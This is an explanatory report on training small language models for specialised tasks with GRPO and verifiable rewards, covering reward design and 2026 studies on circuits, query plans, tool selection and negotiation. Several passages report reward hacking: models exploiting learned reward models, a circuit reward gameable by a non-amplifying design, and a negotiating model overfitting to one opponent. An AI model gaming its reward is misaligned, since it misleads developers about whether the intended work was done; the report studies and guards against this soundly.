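# Training small language models for specialised tasks with reinforcement learning: how the reward limits what they learn

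## How a small model is trained by reward

A small language model is a text-generating neural network small enough to run on modest hardware, such as a laptop or a single graphics card. Developers often want one for a single job, such as turning questions into database queries or pulling the names of people and places out of documents. Reinforcement learning is one way to train the model for that job. The model attempts the task many times, and a program scores the attempts. Training then adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, to make better-scoring attempts more likely and worse-scoring ones less likely. On some narrow tasks, a model trained this way equals or beats models many times its size. The score is the only information about right and wrong that the model gets during this training, so nothing pushes it towards qualities that the score leaves out.

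### What small models are good for

There is no agreed size limit for a small language model. According to *Collaborative Language Models for Semantic IoT Data Processing* (2026), published definitions set the limit between about 5 and 10 billion parameters, and some are based instead on whether the model runs at a practical speed on consumer hardware. *Less Is More* (2026), an account of building a language model into a mobile app, puts the usual limit at 3 billion. This report uses a limit of about 8 billion, which includes the 7- and 8-billion-parameter models used in some of the early work.

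The most obvious advantage of small models is speed on cheap hardware. In *On-Device Language Models for Privacy-Preserving Stress Prediction* (2026), a 0.6-billion-parameter model running on a phone responded in 0.37 to 0.47 seconds and generated about 80 tokens (word fragments) a second, while a 2-billion-parameter model took up to 3.2 seconds. *Sub-Billion, Super-Frontier* (2026) gives a rough estimate of 120 milliseconds for a 360-million-parameter model on a desktop processor to extract one relation, such as who is married to whom, from a text. Running a model locally also avoids fees to a remote provider, and the input never has to leave the machine, which matters for health records or student files. The same paper notes that logs, telemetry and an unsecured disk can still expose the data. Another advantage is stability. The university policy assistant in *Unjamming Deferrals* (2026)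 runs on a 3-billion-parameter model, a fixed file whose behaviour the institution can check once and rely on, whereas the provider of a remote model can change or withdraw it.

Small models handle a narrower range of tasks than large ones and are less reliable. A large model asked for JSON, a strict text format for structured data, will almost always produce valid JSON. *Less Is More* reports that a small model may wrap the JSON in extra formatting, translate the field names into another language, stop halfway, or produce valid JSON with the wrong values. A few lines of code can detect most of these faults, but wrong values are much harder to catch automatically because the format is still correct.

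### Learning from answers and learning from scores

Developers usually adapt a model to a task by supervised fine-tuning. They collect example prompts with good answers, and training raises the probability of each answer token given the prompt and the tokens before it. The model learns to reproduce these answers, which for small models often come from a larger model. Huang, Anupam and colleagues (2025) point out in *RAPID* that the larger model's answers can be very different from anything the small model would write by itself, and that this limits how much the small model gains from copying them.

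Reinforcement learning requires prompts and a way to score the model's outputs, but no example answers. The feedback is much less informative than example answers would be. According to *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), the model typically receives one delayed score for a complete output, and the training algorithm has to assign credit among several hundred tokens.

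Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) uses a program to check the model's output and score it. Kyars, in *What is RLVR?*, lists checkable task outcomes, feedback from running code and formal validation among the possible sources of the score. The older alternative, reinforcement learning from human feedback, trains a second neural network (a reward model) on people's preferences between outputs and uses it to score new ones.

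Two common measures of success are pass@1, the chance that a single attempt at a problem is correct, and pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts is. The two can differ widely in a small model. Huang and colleagues found that the 0.5-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5, an open model from Alibaba, had a pass@1 of 3.2% and a pass@8 of 24.3% on a set of short programming problems. The model could write correct programs but seldom did so on the first try, and reinforcement learning works by reinforcing such occasional successes.

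| Model and training | Pass@1 | Pass@8 | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B, untrained | 3.2% | 24.3% | – |
| after supervised fine-tuning | 5.6% | 35.4% | 2 minutes |
| after reinforcement learning (GRPO) | 6.4% | 37.1% | 22 minutes |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B, untrained | 7.9% | 57.0% | – |
| after supervised fine-tuning | 13.2% | 58.8% | 4 minutes |
| after reinforcement learning (GRPO) | 19.3% | 64.9% | 33 minutes |

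For the smaller model, neither method was clearly better, since the two trained pass@1 figures each have a margin of error of about three points, but reinforcement learning took eleven times as long. The 1.5-billion-parameter model gained noticeably more from reinforcement learning. A third model, a version of Google's Gemma 3, began at 0.9% and finished at 0.0% under both methods. The way reinforcement learning updates a model explains why training can stall when the model almost never succeeds.

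### One step of GRPO

Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) is the algorithm behind most of the work on small models described below. "Policy" is the field's word for the model considered as a rule for choosing the next token. One training step begins with a prompt, from which the model generates a group of G attempts. The choice of G varies a good deal. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), which introduced the algorithm, used 64 attempts per question, while Jayadas, Plaat and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents*, used 5. A program then gives each attempt i a reward rᵢ, and the algorithm converts the rewards into advantages:

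$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mu}{\sigma}$$

where μ is the mean of the group's G rewards and σ is their standard deviation.

The advantage is how far an attempt's score is above or below its group's average, measured in standard deviations of the group's scores. The update makes every token in the attempt more likely if the advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative.

If a group of four attempts earns rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 0, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √((0.75² + 3 × 0.25²) / 4) = 0.433. Subtracting the mean from each reward and dividing by the standard deviation gives the successful attempt an advantage of 0.75 / 0.433 = +1.73 and each failure an advantage of −0.25 / 0.433 = −0.58. The advantages in a group always sum to zero. Rewards of 10, 0, 0 and 0 would give the same advantages, because dividing by the standard deviation removes the scale.

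With three successes and one failure, each success gets an advantage of +0.58 and the failure gets −1.73. The rarer outcome in a group therefore always gets the stronger push. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, notes that this biases training towards prompts with nearly uniform results, and that some researchers therefore don't divide by the standard deviation. This is one of several other ways to scale advantages, but it weakens updates from hard problems that the model has solved only once.

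Now suppose that all four attempts fail. Every reward is 0 and so is the mean, which makes the numerator zero for every attempt. The standard deviation is also zero, so software usually adds a tiny constant to the denominator to make the result 0 instead of an error. The result is also 0 when all four attempts succeed, because GRPO only compares attempts within a group. In both cases the reward contributes nothing to the update, and the time spent generating and scoring the attempts is wasted. How often this happens depends on the group size and the model's starting success rate.

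### Limits on each update

The advantages enter a formula that the training maximises:

$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G} \min\big(\rho_i A_i,\ \text{clip}(\rho_i, 1-\varepsilon, 1+\varepsilon)\,A_i\big) - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})\right]$$

The symbol ρᵢ is the probability of attempt i under the current model divided by its probability under the model that generated it. This ratio starts at 1. Because generating attempts is slow, training programs often make several updates from one batch, and the ratio drifts as they do. The clip limits this drift. With ε at 0.2, the value Jayadas and colleagues used, the successful attempt in the example stops contributing to the update once it is 1.2 times as likely as it was at the start, and each failed attempt stops once it is 0.8 times as likely. Lambert's case-by-case analysis shows that the limit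 applies in only one direction. If an update has accidentally made a successful attempt less likely, the minimum in the formula selects the unclipped term, so the clip does not reduce the correction.

The second limit is the KL penalty, named after the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another. The reference model π_ref is usually a frozen copy of the model from before reinforcement learning. For each token GRPO estimates the divergence as

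$$\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}}{\pi_\theta} - \log\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}}{\pi_\theta} - 1$$

which is zero when the two models give the token the same probability and positive otherwise. A token that has become twice as likely as it was at the start costs 0.19, and one that has become ten times as likely costs 1.40. The coefficient β decides how much this counts. *DeepSeekMath* used 0.04. Jayadas and colleagues used 0.001, at which the doubled token costs about 0.0002, tiny beside an advantage of 1.73. According to Lambert, many recent recipes for training reasoning drop the penalty altogether.

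*Tulu 3* (2024), a project of the Allen Institute for AI, tested progressively weaker penalties for moving away from the starting model. As the model moved further, its average score across many benchmarks usually fell, and its rewards on mathematics did not reliably improve. The case for a strong penalty is weaker when a developer wants a model for one job and may not mind losing some general knowledge, though any benchmark outside the task will show the loss.

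Every token in an attempt shares the same advantage, so a pointless step in a correct solution gets as much credit as the step that solved the problem. Failed attempts partly make up for this, as Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026) observed directly in *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*. They trained a model on symbol-rewriting puzzles in which a program can check each step, and compared GRPO with rejection fine-tuning, which is supervised fine-tuning on the model's own successful attempts. Rejection fine-tuning improved faster at first and then stopped improving, while GRPO kept going. The fine-tuned model copied its successful attempts whole, including their invalid steps. GRPO also used the failed attempts at the same prompt, so steps that appeared more often in failures than in successes became less likely. In a second experiment, on simplifying logic circuits, the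 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 trained with GRPO could find compressed solutions within 16 attempts that it had rarely found in 1,024 attempts before training.

### From learned rewards to checked ones

GRPO began as a way to save memory. The standard algorithm before it, Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), trains a second network, typically about as large as the model itself, to predict how well an attempt will go, and uses that prediction as a baseline. GRPO removes this network and uses the group's average score instead. *DeepSeekMath* applied GRPO to a 7-billion-parameter model, whose accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, rose from 82.9% to 88.2%. The scores used in training still came from a learned reward model.

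*Tulu 3* made the opposite change later in 2024, keeping PPO but replacing the reward model with a function that checked each answer and awarded 10 points if it was correct and 0 otherwise. It also introduced the name RLVR. For the 8-billion-parameter model, this last stage of training took 65 hours on eight GPUs. It raised the GSM8K score from 84.3% to 87.6% but the average over all benchmarks only from 64.4 to 64.8, so the improvement was mostly on tasks close to those the function checked.

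*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) combined the two pieces at a much larger scale. The company DeepSeek took a base model of 671 billion parameters, skipped supervised fine-tuning, and ran GRPO with one reward for a correct final answer and another for placing the reasoning between the required tags. Training raised pass@1 on a competition-level mathematics test from 15.6% to 77.9%. DeepSeek avoided learned reward models for these tasks because it had found that models tend to exploit them in large-scale training, scoring highly without doing the intended work. By 2026 the method had become cheap. Jayadas and colleagues used it to train a 0.8-billion-parameter model to answer questions by searching Wikipedia, and each full run took 120 to 140 dollars of rented computing.

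### Three kinds of reward

A checking program can check the text of the output, what happens when the output runs, or how far the output is from correct. Suppose the task is to write a query in SQL, the standard database language, that answers "How many customers live in Leeds?", and the developer has one reference query.

A pattern-matching reward compares the text of the output with a rule, a keyword or a reference string. An execution-output reward is based on running the output and, here, comparing its result with that of the reference query. A distance-based reward gives a graded score for how close the output, or its result, is to the correct one. A common measure is edit distance, the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one string into another. Dividing this distance by the length of the longer string and subtracting the quotient from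 1 gives a score between 0 and 1.

| Output | Pattern-matching (identical text) | Execution-output (same result) | Distance-based (edit distance) |
|---|---|---|---|
| `SELECT COUNT(*) FROM customers WHERE city = 'Leeds'` (the reference) | 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| `SELECT COUNT(id) FROM customers WHERE city = 'Leeds'` | 0 | 1 | 0.96 |
| `SELECT COUNT(*) FROM customers WHERE city = 'Leads'` | 0 | 0 | 0.98 |

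The second query is correct as long as every customer has an id, but strict text comparison rejects it. The third is useless because of a one-letter mistake, yet edit distance ranks it above the second. Only execution scores all three correctly, and it requires a working database and a query that runs.

Common checks fit the same scheme. Yang and colleagues list regular expressions that test an answer's format and comparisons of a final answer with the known one, both of which match patterns. They also list unit tests, which execute code, and comparisons of a generated program's syntax tree with a reference program's, which measure distance.

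### Sparse and dense rewards

A sparse reward is zero for nearly all attempts, while a dense one distinguishes among imperfect attempts. Whether a reward is sparse depends on the model as well as the reward. A strict right-or-wrong check is sparse for a model that succeeds once in a hundred attempts but informative for one that succeeds half the time. This matters with GRPO because a sparse reward produces many groups in which every attempt gets the same score.

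Jayadas and colleagues compared three rewards for training their search model. The sparse reward gave 1 for an answer that matched the reference word for word and 0 otherwise. The two dense rewards were based on the share of words the answer had in common with the reference, and one of them also gave at least 0.1 to any well-formed response. They trained the model three times with each reward. At the same point in training, the average exact-match score was 0.271 with the sparse reward, 0.305 and 0.307 with the dense ones, and 0.092 for the untrained model. The sparse reward produced the lowest score of the three rewards in all three runs, even though it was the one that directly rewarded exact matches.

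Equal-score groups are the natural explanation, but the researchers offer it only as a hypothesis because they did not record how much the rewards varied within each group. On questions that needed several facts, the model trained on the sparse reward broke off without an answer in 22.8% of attempts, against 12.7% and 5.0% for the models trained on the other rewards, but its finished attempts were about as good as theirs. This suggests a more specific explanation, that the model had little incentive to finish because the sparse reward gives 0 to both wrong and unfinished answers. The evidence is limited, since the study tested only one model, with three runs per reward. It also used groups of only five, and larger groups might have solved the problem without a change of reward. The researchers also cite a study of models with at least 3 billion parameters in which a plain word-overlap reward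 did worse than exact matching because the model stopped giving answers at all.

*The Peril of Preference* (2025) examines a problem with dense rewards. GRPO compares attempts only with one another, so it can give a positive advantage to an attempt that failed. Suppose four attempts are all wrong and a dense reward scores them 0.6, 0.2, 0 and 0. The mean is 0.2 and the standard deviation is 0.245, so the best of the four has an advantage of +1.63, nearly as high as the +1.73 of the single correct attempt in the earlier example. Reinforcing a failed attempt helps if a higher score means that the model is closer to solving the task. The misspelt query that scored 0.98 would be reinforced in the same way.

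## When a small model matches a larger one on a single task

When a small model is reported to match a larger one, the small model has usually been trained for the task, while the large one has only been given a prompt. That is the right comparison for someone deciding whether to train a model or pay for an existing one. It does not show that size doesn't matter, because the large model might have improved just as much with the same training.

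A small model could match a larger one on a single task for four plausible reasons. The task may need little stored knowledge because the prompt contains nearly everything relevant. The small model may already succeed sometimes, so training only has to make it succeed reliably. The larger model may not have been trained on the particular tool or output format. Or a simulator or database may have given the small model feedback during training that the larger model never had. These explanations can be tested against four projects from 2026, whose models adjust electronic circuits, plan database queries, choose software tools and negotiate sales.

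### Making an occasional success reliable

*SLIC* (Xu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) has the most striking numbers. It trained the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 with a circuit simulator to choose the dimensions of an amplifier's transistors. The designer has already chosen the topology, which is the set of components and the connections between them. The dimensions must make the amplifier meet its targets, and a change that improves one property often worsens another. At each turn, the model reads a description of the circuit, the targets and the latest measurements, then proposes changes such as making one transistor's channel 50% longer. It has eight turns to meet four targets within 5%: gain (how much the circuit amplifies), power consumption, bandwidth (the range of frequencies it handles) and phase margin (a measure of stability).

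The researchers began with supervised fine-tuning. To generate the data, they had DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, an open model with 763 billion parameters, improve circuits without explicit targets. They then labelled each run with the best performance it had reached, as if that had been the target. After discarding invalid and unhelpful steps, they had 6,233 training examples. Next, they trained the small model with an adapted form of GRPO. At each turn, the model proposes eight alternative changes to the same circuit, and the simulator tests them all. One valid proposal becomes the starting point for the next turn, but all eight contribute to the update.

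The table gives the percentage of tasks solved in one run. The trained topologies are 35 amplifier designs that appeared in training, with 840 test tasks, and the unseen topologies are six other designs, with 240 test tasks.

| Method | Trained topologies, 4 turns | Trained topologies, 8 turns | Unseen topologies, 8 turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 4B, untrained | 1.7 | 2.3 | 4.4 |
| after supervised fine-tuning | 13.5 | 26.5 | 19.9 |
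| after GRPO, next circuit chosen at random | 74.9 | 87.1 | 70.6 |
| after GRPO, better circuits favoured | 72.5 | 84.3 | 72.6 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash (763B) | 21.2 | 38.6 | 26.7 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 67.1 | 90.6 | 86.2 |
| Bayesian optimisation (no language model) | 43.4 | 61.6 | 31.8 |

The small model performed worse than DeepSeek after being trained to imitate it, but scored 48.5 points higher than DeepSeek after reinforcement learning. The two headline figures, 87.1% and 72.6%, come from different versions of the trained model, though the difference between those versions on unseen topologies is not statistically significant. A third version, which always continued from the best-scoring proposal, reached only 66.5% and 43.9%, so some variety in the training circuits evidently helped.

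There is good evidence here that training made occasional successes reliable. Before GRPO, the fine-tuned model solved far more tasks when it had many tries at each, so it could already produce good sequences of changes. After GRPO, it succeeded more often with one try than it previously had with 32. Xu and colleagues take this to mean that training concentrated probability on strategies the model could already use. Researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning also adds new abilities, but the logic-circuit experiment by Abdulsalam and colleagues suggests that it sometimes does.

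Models with similar success rates before training can end up with different results. The older Qwen3, with 8 billion parameters, initially solved 1.4% of tasks on the trained topologies, compared with 2.3% for the newer 4-billion-parameter model. After the same two-stage training, the older model reached only 39.8%. In this case, the generation of the starting model mattered much more than its size. Within the newer generation, a 9-billion-parameter model beat the 4-billion-parameter one by 1.8 points on trained topologies and 5.5 on unseen ones.

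### Feedback from a simulator or a database

During the test, DeepSeek and GPT-6 Astra could also use the simulator for up to eight turns. The small model's advantage was its practice with the simulator during training, and how much it gained from that practice depended on the reward.

A circuit earns partial credit when it misses its target for gain, bandwidth or power. For gain and bandwidth, the credit is the measured value divided by the target, and for power it is the target divided by the measured value. Phase margin counts as either right or wrong. For example, an amplifier that has three-quarters of the required gain, uses twice the permitted power and meets its other two targets receives a reward of (0.75 + 0.5 + 1 + 1) / 4 = 0.81. A design scores below 1 if it misses any target and between 1 and 1.5 if it meets them all, depending on how comfortably it does so.

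The extra credit for comfortable margins addresses the problem of equal scores in GRPO, because eight successful attempts in a group can still receive different scores. Adding it raised the success rate by 8.5 points on trained topologies and 12.1 points on unseen ones, in runs that already skipped uninformative groups.

A reward that averages measurements can also be exploited. A circuit that amplifies nothing can use very little power, and a plain average would give it full credit for low power use. The researchers therefore withhold the credit for power, bandwidth and phase margin unless the gain is positive, and apply a similar rule to circuits that badly distort the signal. Without these rules, the success rate fell from 87.1% to 82.8% on trained topologies and from 70.6% to 63.6% on unseen ones.

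Training over several turns mattered even more. A version trained with the same reward, but only on single changes, scored 61.6% in eight-turn tests. It had never had to respond to the results of its own earlier changes. Training over four turns was enough to fix this, and that version scored 89.5%, slightly above the main one.

Feedback during training explains a large part of the small model's improvement, but a larger model may not need the same training. GPT-6 Astra, with a prompt and the simulator, beat the small model at eight turns. At four turns, the small model led by 74.9% to 67.1%, which suggests that it had learned to make better early changes, while Astra made more use of the later turns.

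Databases offer feedback that is nearly as direct. An SQL query states what information to find, and the database's planner decides how to find it, for example in which order to combine the tables. Postgres, a widely used open-source database, picks a plan by estimating how many rows each step will produce, so poor estimates can lead to slow plans. Bansal (2026), in *Training a 4B model to produce 81% faster query plans than Postgres*, trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model to add hints to a query that steer Postgres towards a different plan. The reward depends on how long Postgres then takes to run the query.

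In Bansal's illustration the default plan takes 118 milliseconds. A hinted plan that takes 74 milliseconds scores +0.47, and one that takes 163 scores −0.32. These figures match the natural logarithm of the default time divided by the new time:

$$r = \ln\frac{t_{\text{default}}}{t_{\text{new}}}$$

On this scale, a plan that is twice as fast scores +0.69 and one that is twice as slow scores −0.69. The reward is hard to exploit because hints change how Postgres finds the rows but not which rows it returns. Its weakness is that the measurements are noisy. The same plan can run faster or slower depending on what is already in the computer's memory, so a poor plan can score well by chance. Bansal built a test rig to limit this noise and changed GRPO's scoring to cope with what remained.

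Before training, the model could not produce a plan for 99 of 113 test queries, all of which join many tables. It learned first from about 500 recorded runs by GPT-6 Astra and then through reinforcement learning. After training, its plans cut latency across the 113 queries by 44.7% compared with the default plans, making them about 1.81 times as fast.

This is an impressive change in a model that could hardly do the task at all, but the figure compares it with Postgres, not with a larger language model. Beating Postgres's default plans is also easier than it may sound, because they are known to leave plenty of room for improvement. *LOGER* (Chen, Gao and colleagues, 2023) reported plans 2.07 times as fast as Postgres's on the same benchmark, using a much more specialised machine-learning system, though the set-ups differ too much to rank the two systems.

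### Unfamiliar tools and formats

The tool-selection project is the best test of whether a larger model loses because the procedure is unfamiliar. An AI assistant may have access to thousands of software tools for tasks such as booking flights or checking the weather. The tools' descriptions do not all fit into a prompt, so the assistant has to search for the tools it needs. In *Training Small Language Models for Transferable Tool Selection*, Zhou, Magesh and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters to do this in a fixed sequence. The model splits a request into steps, a keyword search returns up to 15 candidate tools for each step, and the model picks one of them.

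Reinforcement learning used separate rewards for splitting the request and for picking a tool. Picking earned 1 for the reference tool and 0 for anything else. The reward for splitting depended on what the keyword search found. Its precision is the share of steps whose search returned a needed tool that no earlier step had already claimed. Its recall gives each needed tool 1 divided by its position in the search results, and averages this over all the needed tools. The reward combines the two:

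$$R_{\text{plan}} = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

Suppose a request needs two tools and the model writes three steps. The search for one step ranks a needed tool first, the search for another ranks the other needed tool second, and the third search finds nothing useful. Precision is 2/3, recall is (1 + 1/2) / 2 = 0.75, and the reward is 0.71. A partly correct plan can therefore earn partial credit. However, the reward measures how well the wording of each step works in the search, which is not quite the same as whether the plan is sensible.

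The main test used 2,124 requests from the public ToolBench collection. A request counted as solved only if the chosen set of tools matched the reference exactly. The three trained models solved 37.6%, 40.3% and 41.5%, in order of size. The comparison model, Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, solved 10.1% with the same fixed sequence. It has 402 billion parameters and had also written the examples for supervised fine-tuning.

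That last figure is misleading on its own. Zhou and colleagues also tried Maverick with three other procedures, and it solved 28.4% when it could write and revise its own searches and 30.6% when it could reason and search freely. With the fixed sequence, the untrained 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 solved 20.5%, twice as many as Maverick, which is fifty times its size, so Maverick evidently handled that sequence badly. An unfamiliar procedure can therefore account for most of an apparent gap between models, and the fair figure to compare with 41.5% is 30.6%.

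Even the remaining 11 points may not all reflect better tool selection. ToolBench took its reference tools from recorded solutions, some of which included tools the request did not require. The researchers filtered these out, partly using Maverick, and applied the same filter to the training and test data. A model trained on thousands of such requests can learn how finely the references tend to divide a task, whereas a model with only a few examples in its prompt may choose a reasonable set of tools and still fail because it included one too many. Learning such conventions is useful to a developer whose own references reflect what users need, but it is weaker evidence of general skill.

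Supervised fine-tuning also contributed much of the improvement. On its own, it raised the 8-billion-parameter model's score from 20.5% to 36.2%, while reinforcement learning alone raised it to 35.7%. Combining the two raised it to 41.5%.

### How much knowledge the task needs

If a task needs little stored knowledge, a trained model's skill should transfer to new material described in the prompt. The tool-selection models are a good test of this because every candidate tool comes with a description. The table shows the percentage of requests solved by the 8-billion-parameter model, trained only on the main ToolBench set, and by Maverick, using the procedure that worked best for it.

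| Test set | What is new | Qwen3 8B, untrained | Qwen3 8B, trained | Maverick, best procedure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ToolBench, main set | new requests only | 20.5 | 41.5 | 30.6 |
| ToolBench, larger set | mostly new tools from the same marketplace | 11.2 | 25.8 | 20.8 |
| Gorilla | new tools, one per request | 8.0 | 29.9 | 16.0 |
| CRAFT | new tools, one per request | 53.4 | 69.0 | 47.9 |
| TaskBench | new domains, several tools per request | 55.3 | 72.8 | 80.6 |

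Training improved the small model on every set, so the skill does carry over. But the larger model does better on TaskBench, the one set that combines unfamiliar domains with requests needing several tools. Zhou and colleagues conclude that dividing a request into steps takes some knowledge of the domain, while matching a tool's description to a single step takes much less. The CRAFT result needs some care because the small model was ahead of Maverick there even before training.

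Replacing the keyword search with one designed for ToolBench's tools raised success at all three sizes without retraining. This is further evidence that the model had learned something more general than how to get good results from one search program.

The circuit model also has access to most of the information it needs, including the circuit's structure and the state of each transistor. When it was tested on simulations of five other manufacturing processes that were not in its training, its success rate on unseen topologies fell modestly, from 72.6% to between 61.9% and 71.0%. The unseen topologies themselves reduced its success more, and it was oddly weak on the simple ones. It solved 52.9% on two structurally simple topologies, compared with 93.8% for GPT-6 Astra, though the two models tied at 82.5% on four complex ones. Transistor count is a poor guide to difficulty here, because one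 of the simplest circuits required both a large increase in bandwidth and a large cut in power.

The hardest test used a commercial process kit from the chipmaker TSMC, a confidential model of its transistors that is much more detailed than the public simulation. The version of the trained model that had scored 70.6% on unseen topologies now scored 49.9%, and its score on trained topologies fell from 86.9% to 55.8%. Part of the drop may be because the researchers set the targets using the public simulation, and some combinations of targets may be harder to reach on the real process. The trained model still beat the version with only supervised fine-tuning by about 29 points. When both the circuit and the process are new, success is likely to be nearer 50% than 87%, at least until the model has practised on the real process. More turns can recover some of the loss on unfamiliar circuits. In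 the public simulation, 32 turns raised success on unseen topologies to as much as 83.2%.

### When larger models keep their lead

Negotiation looks like another good candidate, because the prompt describes all the terms under negotiation and a program can calculate exactly how good the final deal is. Tabacof and Joglekar (2026), in *Do Small Language Models Learn to Negotiate?*, trained four sizes of Google's Gemma 4 (2.3, 4.5, 12 and 31 billion parameters) as sellers. Each negotiation covers 7 to 10 terms, such as price and delivery. On some terms the two sides want opposite things, while on others a trade can benefit both. Neither side knows how much the other cares about each term. The seller's reward is the deal's value to the seller, on a scale from 0 for its worst possible contract to 1 for its best, or −0.3 if there is no deal. Badly formatted turns and prolonging the talks reduce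 the reward slightly.

GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4-mini played the buyer during training. In the test, every seller faced the same 1,152 negotiations against two other buyers, Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Terra. The researchers trained every model at a standard learning rate, which sets the size of each update, and at three times that rate.

| Seller | Untrained score | Gain at the standard rate | Score at the tripled rate |
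|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 2.3B | 0.423 | +0.001 | 0.460 |
| Gemma 4 4.5B | 0.429 | +0.023 | 0.518 |
| Gemma 4 12B | 0.525 | +0.063 | 0.601 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.542 | +0.078 | 0.623 |

At the standard rate, the larger models gained more, even though they started higher. Tripling the rate helped the two smallest models most, so a poor result at one setting is not enough reason to give up on a small model. The models' ranking did not change, however, and the trained 2.3-billion-parameter model still scored below the untrained 12-billion-parameter one. The task required little knowledge and had an exact reward, but these advantages did not make up for the small models' size, possibly because good bargaining depends on inferring what the other side wants and planning several moves ahead.

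The study does not fully isolate the effect of model size. The two smallest models have a different architecture from the two largest, and training the largest took at least six times as much computation as training the smallest. Each combination of size and learning rate had only one training run, so the variation in scores between repeated runs is unknown.

Sonnet 5 and Terra also played the seller and scored 0.515 and 0.504, about level with the trained 4.5-billion-parameter model at 0.518. But the untrained 12-billion-parameter Gemma scored 0.525. Matching frontier models in this game is therefore a modest achievement, since their greater general ability seems to bring little advantage.

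The way the trained sellers improved follows closely from their reward, which counts only the seller's side of the deal. At the standard rate, the buyer's loss equalled 88% of the seller's gain for the 12-billion-parameter model and 93% for the 31-billion-parameter model, so the combined value of the deals hardly changed. At the tripled rate, the buyer's loss was only about half of the seller's gain, so both models had also become better at finding trades that increased the combined value.

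In one run, the average score concealed that the model had learned to do well against one kind of opponent more than it had learned to negotiate. At ten times the standard rate, the 2.3-billion-parameter seller gained 0.050, more than at either lower rate. But it scored far better against Terra, which comes from the same family as the buyers used in training, than against Sonnet 5. The gap was 0.175, compared with 0.032 to 0.079 for the other versions of the seller. In 91.6% of its turns, fragments of code meant for the scoring program also leaked into the message to the buyer.

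The advantage of training was also harder to see in used-car sales, which the researchers had kept out of the training data. Only two of the eight trained models improved there by more than the margin of error. The test used 128 negotiations per model, too few to settle whether the other six had failed to carry their skill over.

### Was the comparison fair?

A fair comparison gives the larger model the same tools, number of turns and information as the small one. It also gives the larger model a procedure that suits it, which is easy to overlook. Maverick's score tripled when the researchers stopped making it follow the small model's routine. It also matters whether the larger model is one that anybody would choose today.

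| Study | Larger models | Tools and turns | What only the small model had | Up to date? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, GPT-6 Astra | same simulator, eight turns | DeepSeek's examples and practice in the simulator | yes, both from 2026 |
| Zhou and colleagues | Llama 4 Maverick | same keyword search in three of four procedures | training on requests from the same collection | no, released in April 2025 |
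| Tabacof and Joglekar | Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.6 Terra | same negotiations and rules, different sampling settings | practice against two other buyers | recent, but a generation behind GPT-6 Astra in Terra's case |

The circuit study is the fairest of the three, but its result depends heavily on which larger model is used for comparison. The small model scores 48.5 points higher than DeepSeek and 3.5 points lower than GPT-6 Astra. DeepSeek was weak on this task, since Bayesian optimisation, a standard numerical search method that uses no language model, beat it by 23 points. DeepSeek also scored 35.3% on one half of the tasks and 41.9% on the other, which was run at a different time, while Astra's scores on the two halves were within a point of each other. Xu and colleagues suspect that the provider had changed the DeepSeek model or the software running it, which is a risk in any test of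 a remote model.

An earlier version of their experiment, with three targets instead of four and an older Qwen model with 7 billion parameters, gave a different result again. The larger model this time was DeepSeek-V4-Pro, with 1.6 trillion parameters. On trained topologies, the best version of the small model solved 65.0% and the large model 67.9%, but on unseen ones the small model led by 66.1% to 58.7%. A single margin is therefore weak evidence of how a small model would compare with large models in general.

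The tool-selection study is the weakest on this point. Its researchers took care to find a good procedure for Maverick, but that model was 18 months old by October 2026. The result shows that training can make an 8-billion-parameter model better than a large model from early 2025. It doesn't show how a current large model would do.

### Cost per task

Only the circuit study, out of the four, gives enough detail to work out what the larger models cost per task. Its researchers spent about 227 dollars running DeepSeek three times on each of 1,080 tasks, or about 7 cents a run, and about 276 dollars running GPT-6 Astra once on each, or about 26 cents a run. They give no equivalent figure for the small model, whose reinforcement learning took 39 hours on two Nvidia B200 processors.

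At these prices, training saves money only if there are many tasks to run. Suppose a developer spends 2,000 dollars on preparing and training a small model that then costs almost nothing to run. The developer would recover the money after about 7,800 runs if the model replaced Astra, or nearly 29,000 if it replaced DeepSeek. The developer's own time would probably cost more than the computing. If longer tasks raised the larger model's cost to 4 dollars a run, 500 runs would be enough.

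Training a model for a single task can save a good deal of money even when the model isn't small. Thinking Machines' *Putting Task Expertise into RL Achieves State-of-the-Art Performance on Text-to-SQL* describes a model that writes SQL queries more accurately than Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra at 12 to 15% of their cost, or 56 cents a task compared with roughly 4 dollars. The model appears from its name to be built on Kimi K2.6, a large open model.

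Smaller models also need less memory. The trained negotiators with 4.5 billion and 12 billion parameters each fit on one processor with 48 gigabytes. The untrained 31-billion-parameter model needed four such processors, and the trained 12-billion-parameter model beat it. Tabacof and Joglekar did not measure speed or running costs, so the saving per negotiation is unknown.

### Deciding whether to try

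The case for training a small model is strongest when a current large model is unavailable or too expensive. Circuit designers often cannot send a manufacturer's process kit to an outside company, so it matters little to them that GPT-6 Astra would score higher. Their alternatives are an untrained local model, ordinary numerical search and an engineer's time. A large, steady volume of similar tasks also strengthens the case, because it spreads the cost of training.

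The prompt should contain most of what the model needs for the task, and a program should be able to check the result accurately and with little computation. The program should be able to measure small improvements, such as those in a query's speed or an amplifier's gain. It also helps if the model can respond to feedback over several turns. All the small models that did well on circuits, query plans and tool selection had first learned from a larger model's examples. Access to a capable larger model is therefore an advantage, but its licence must permit training on its outputs.

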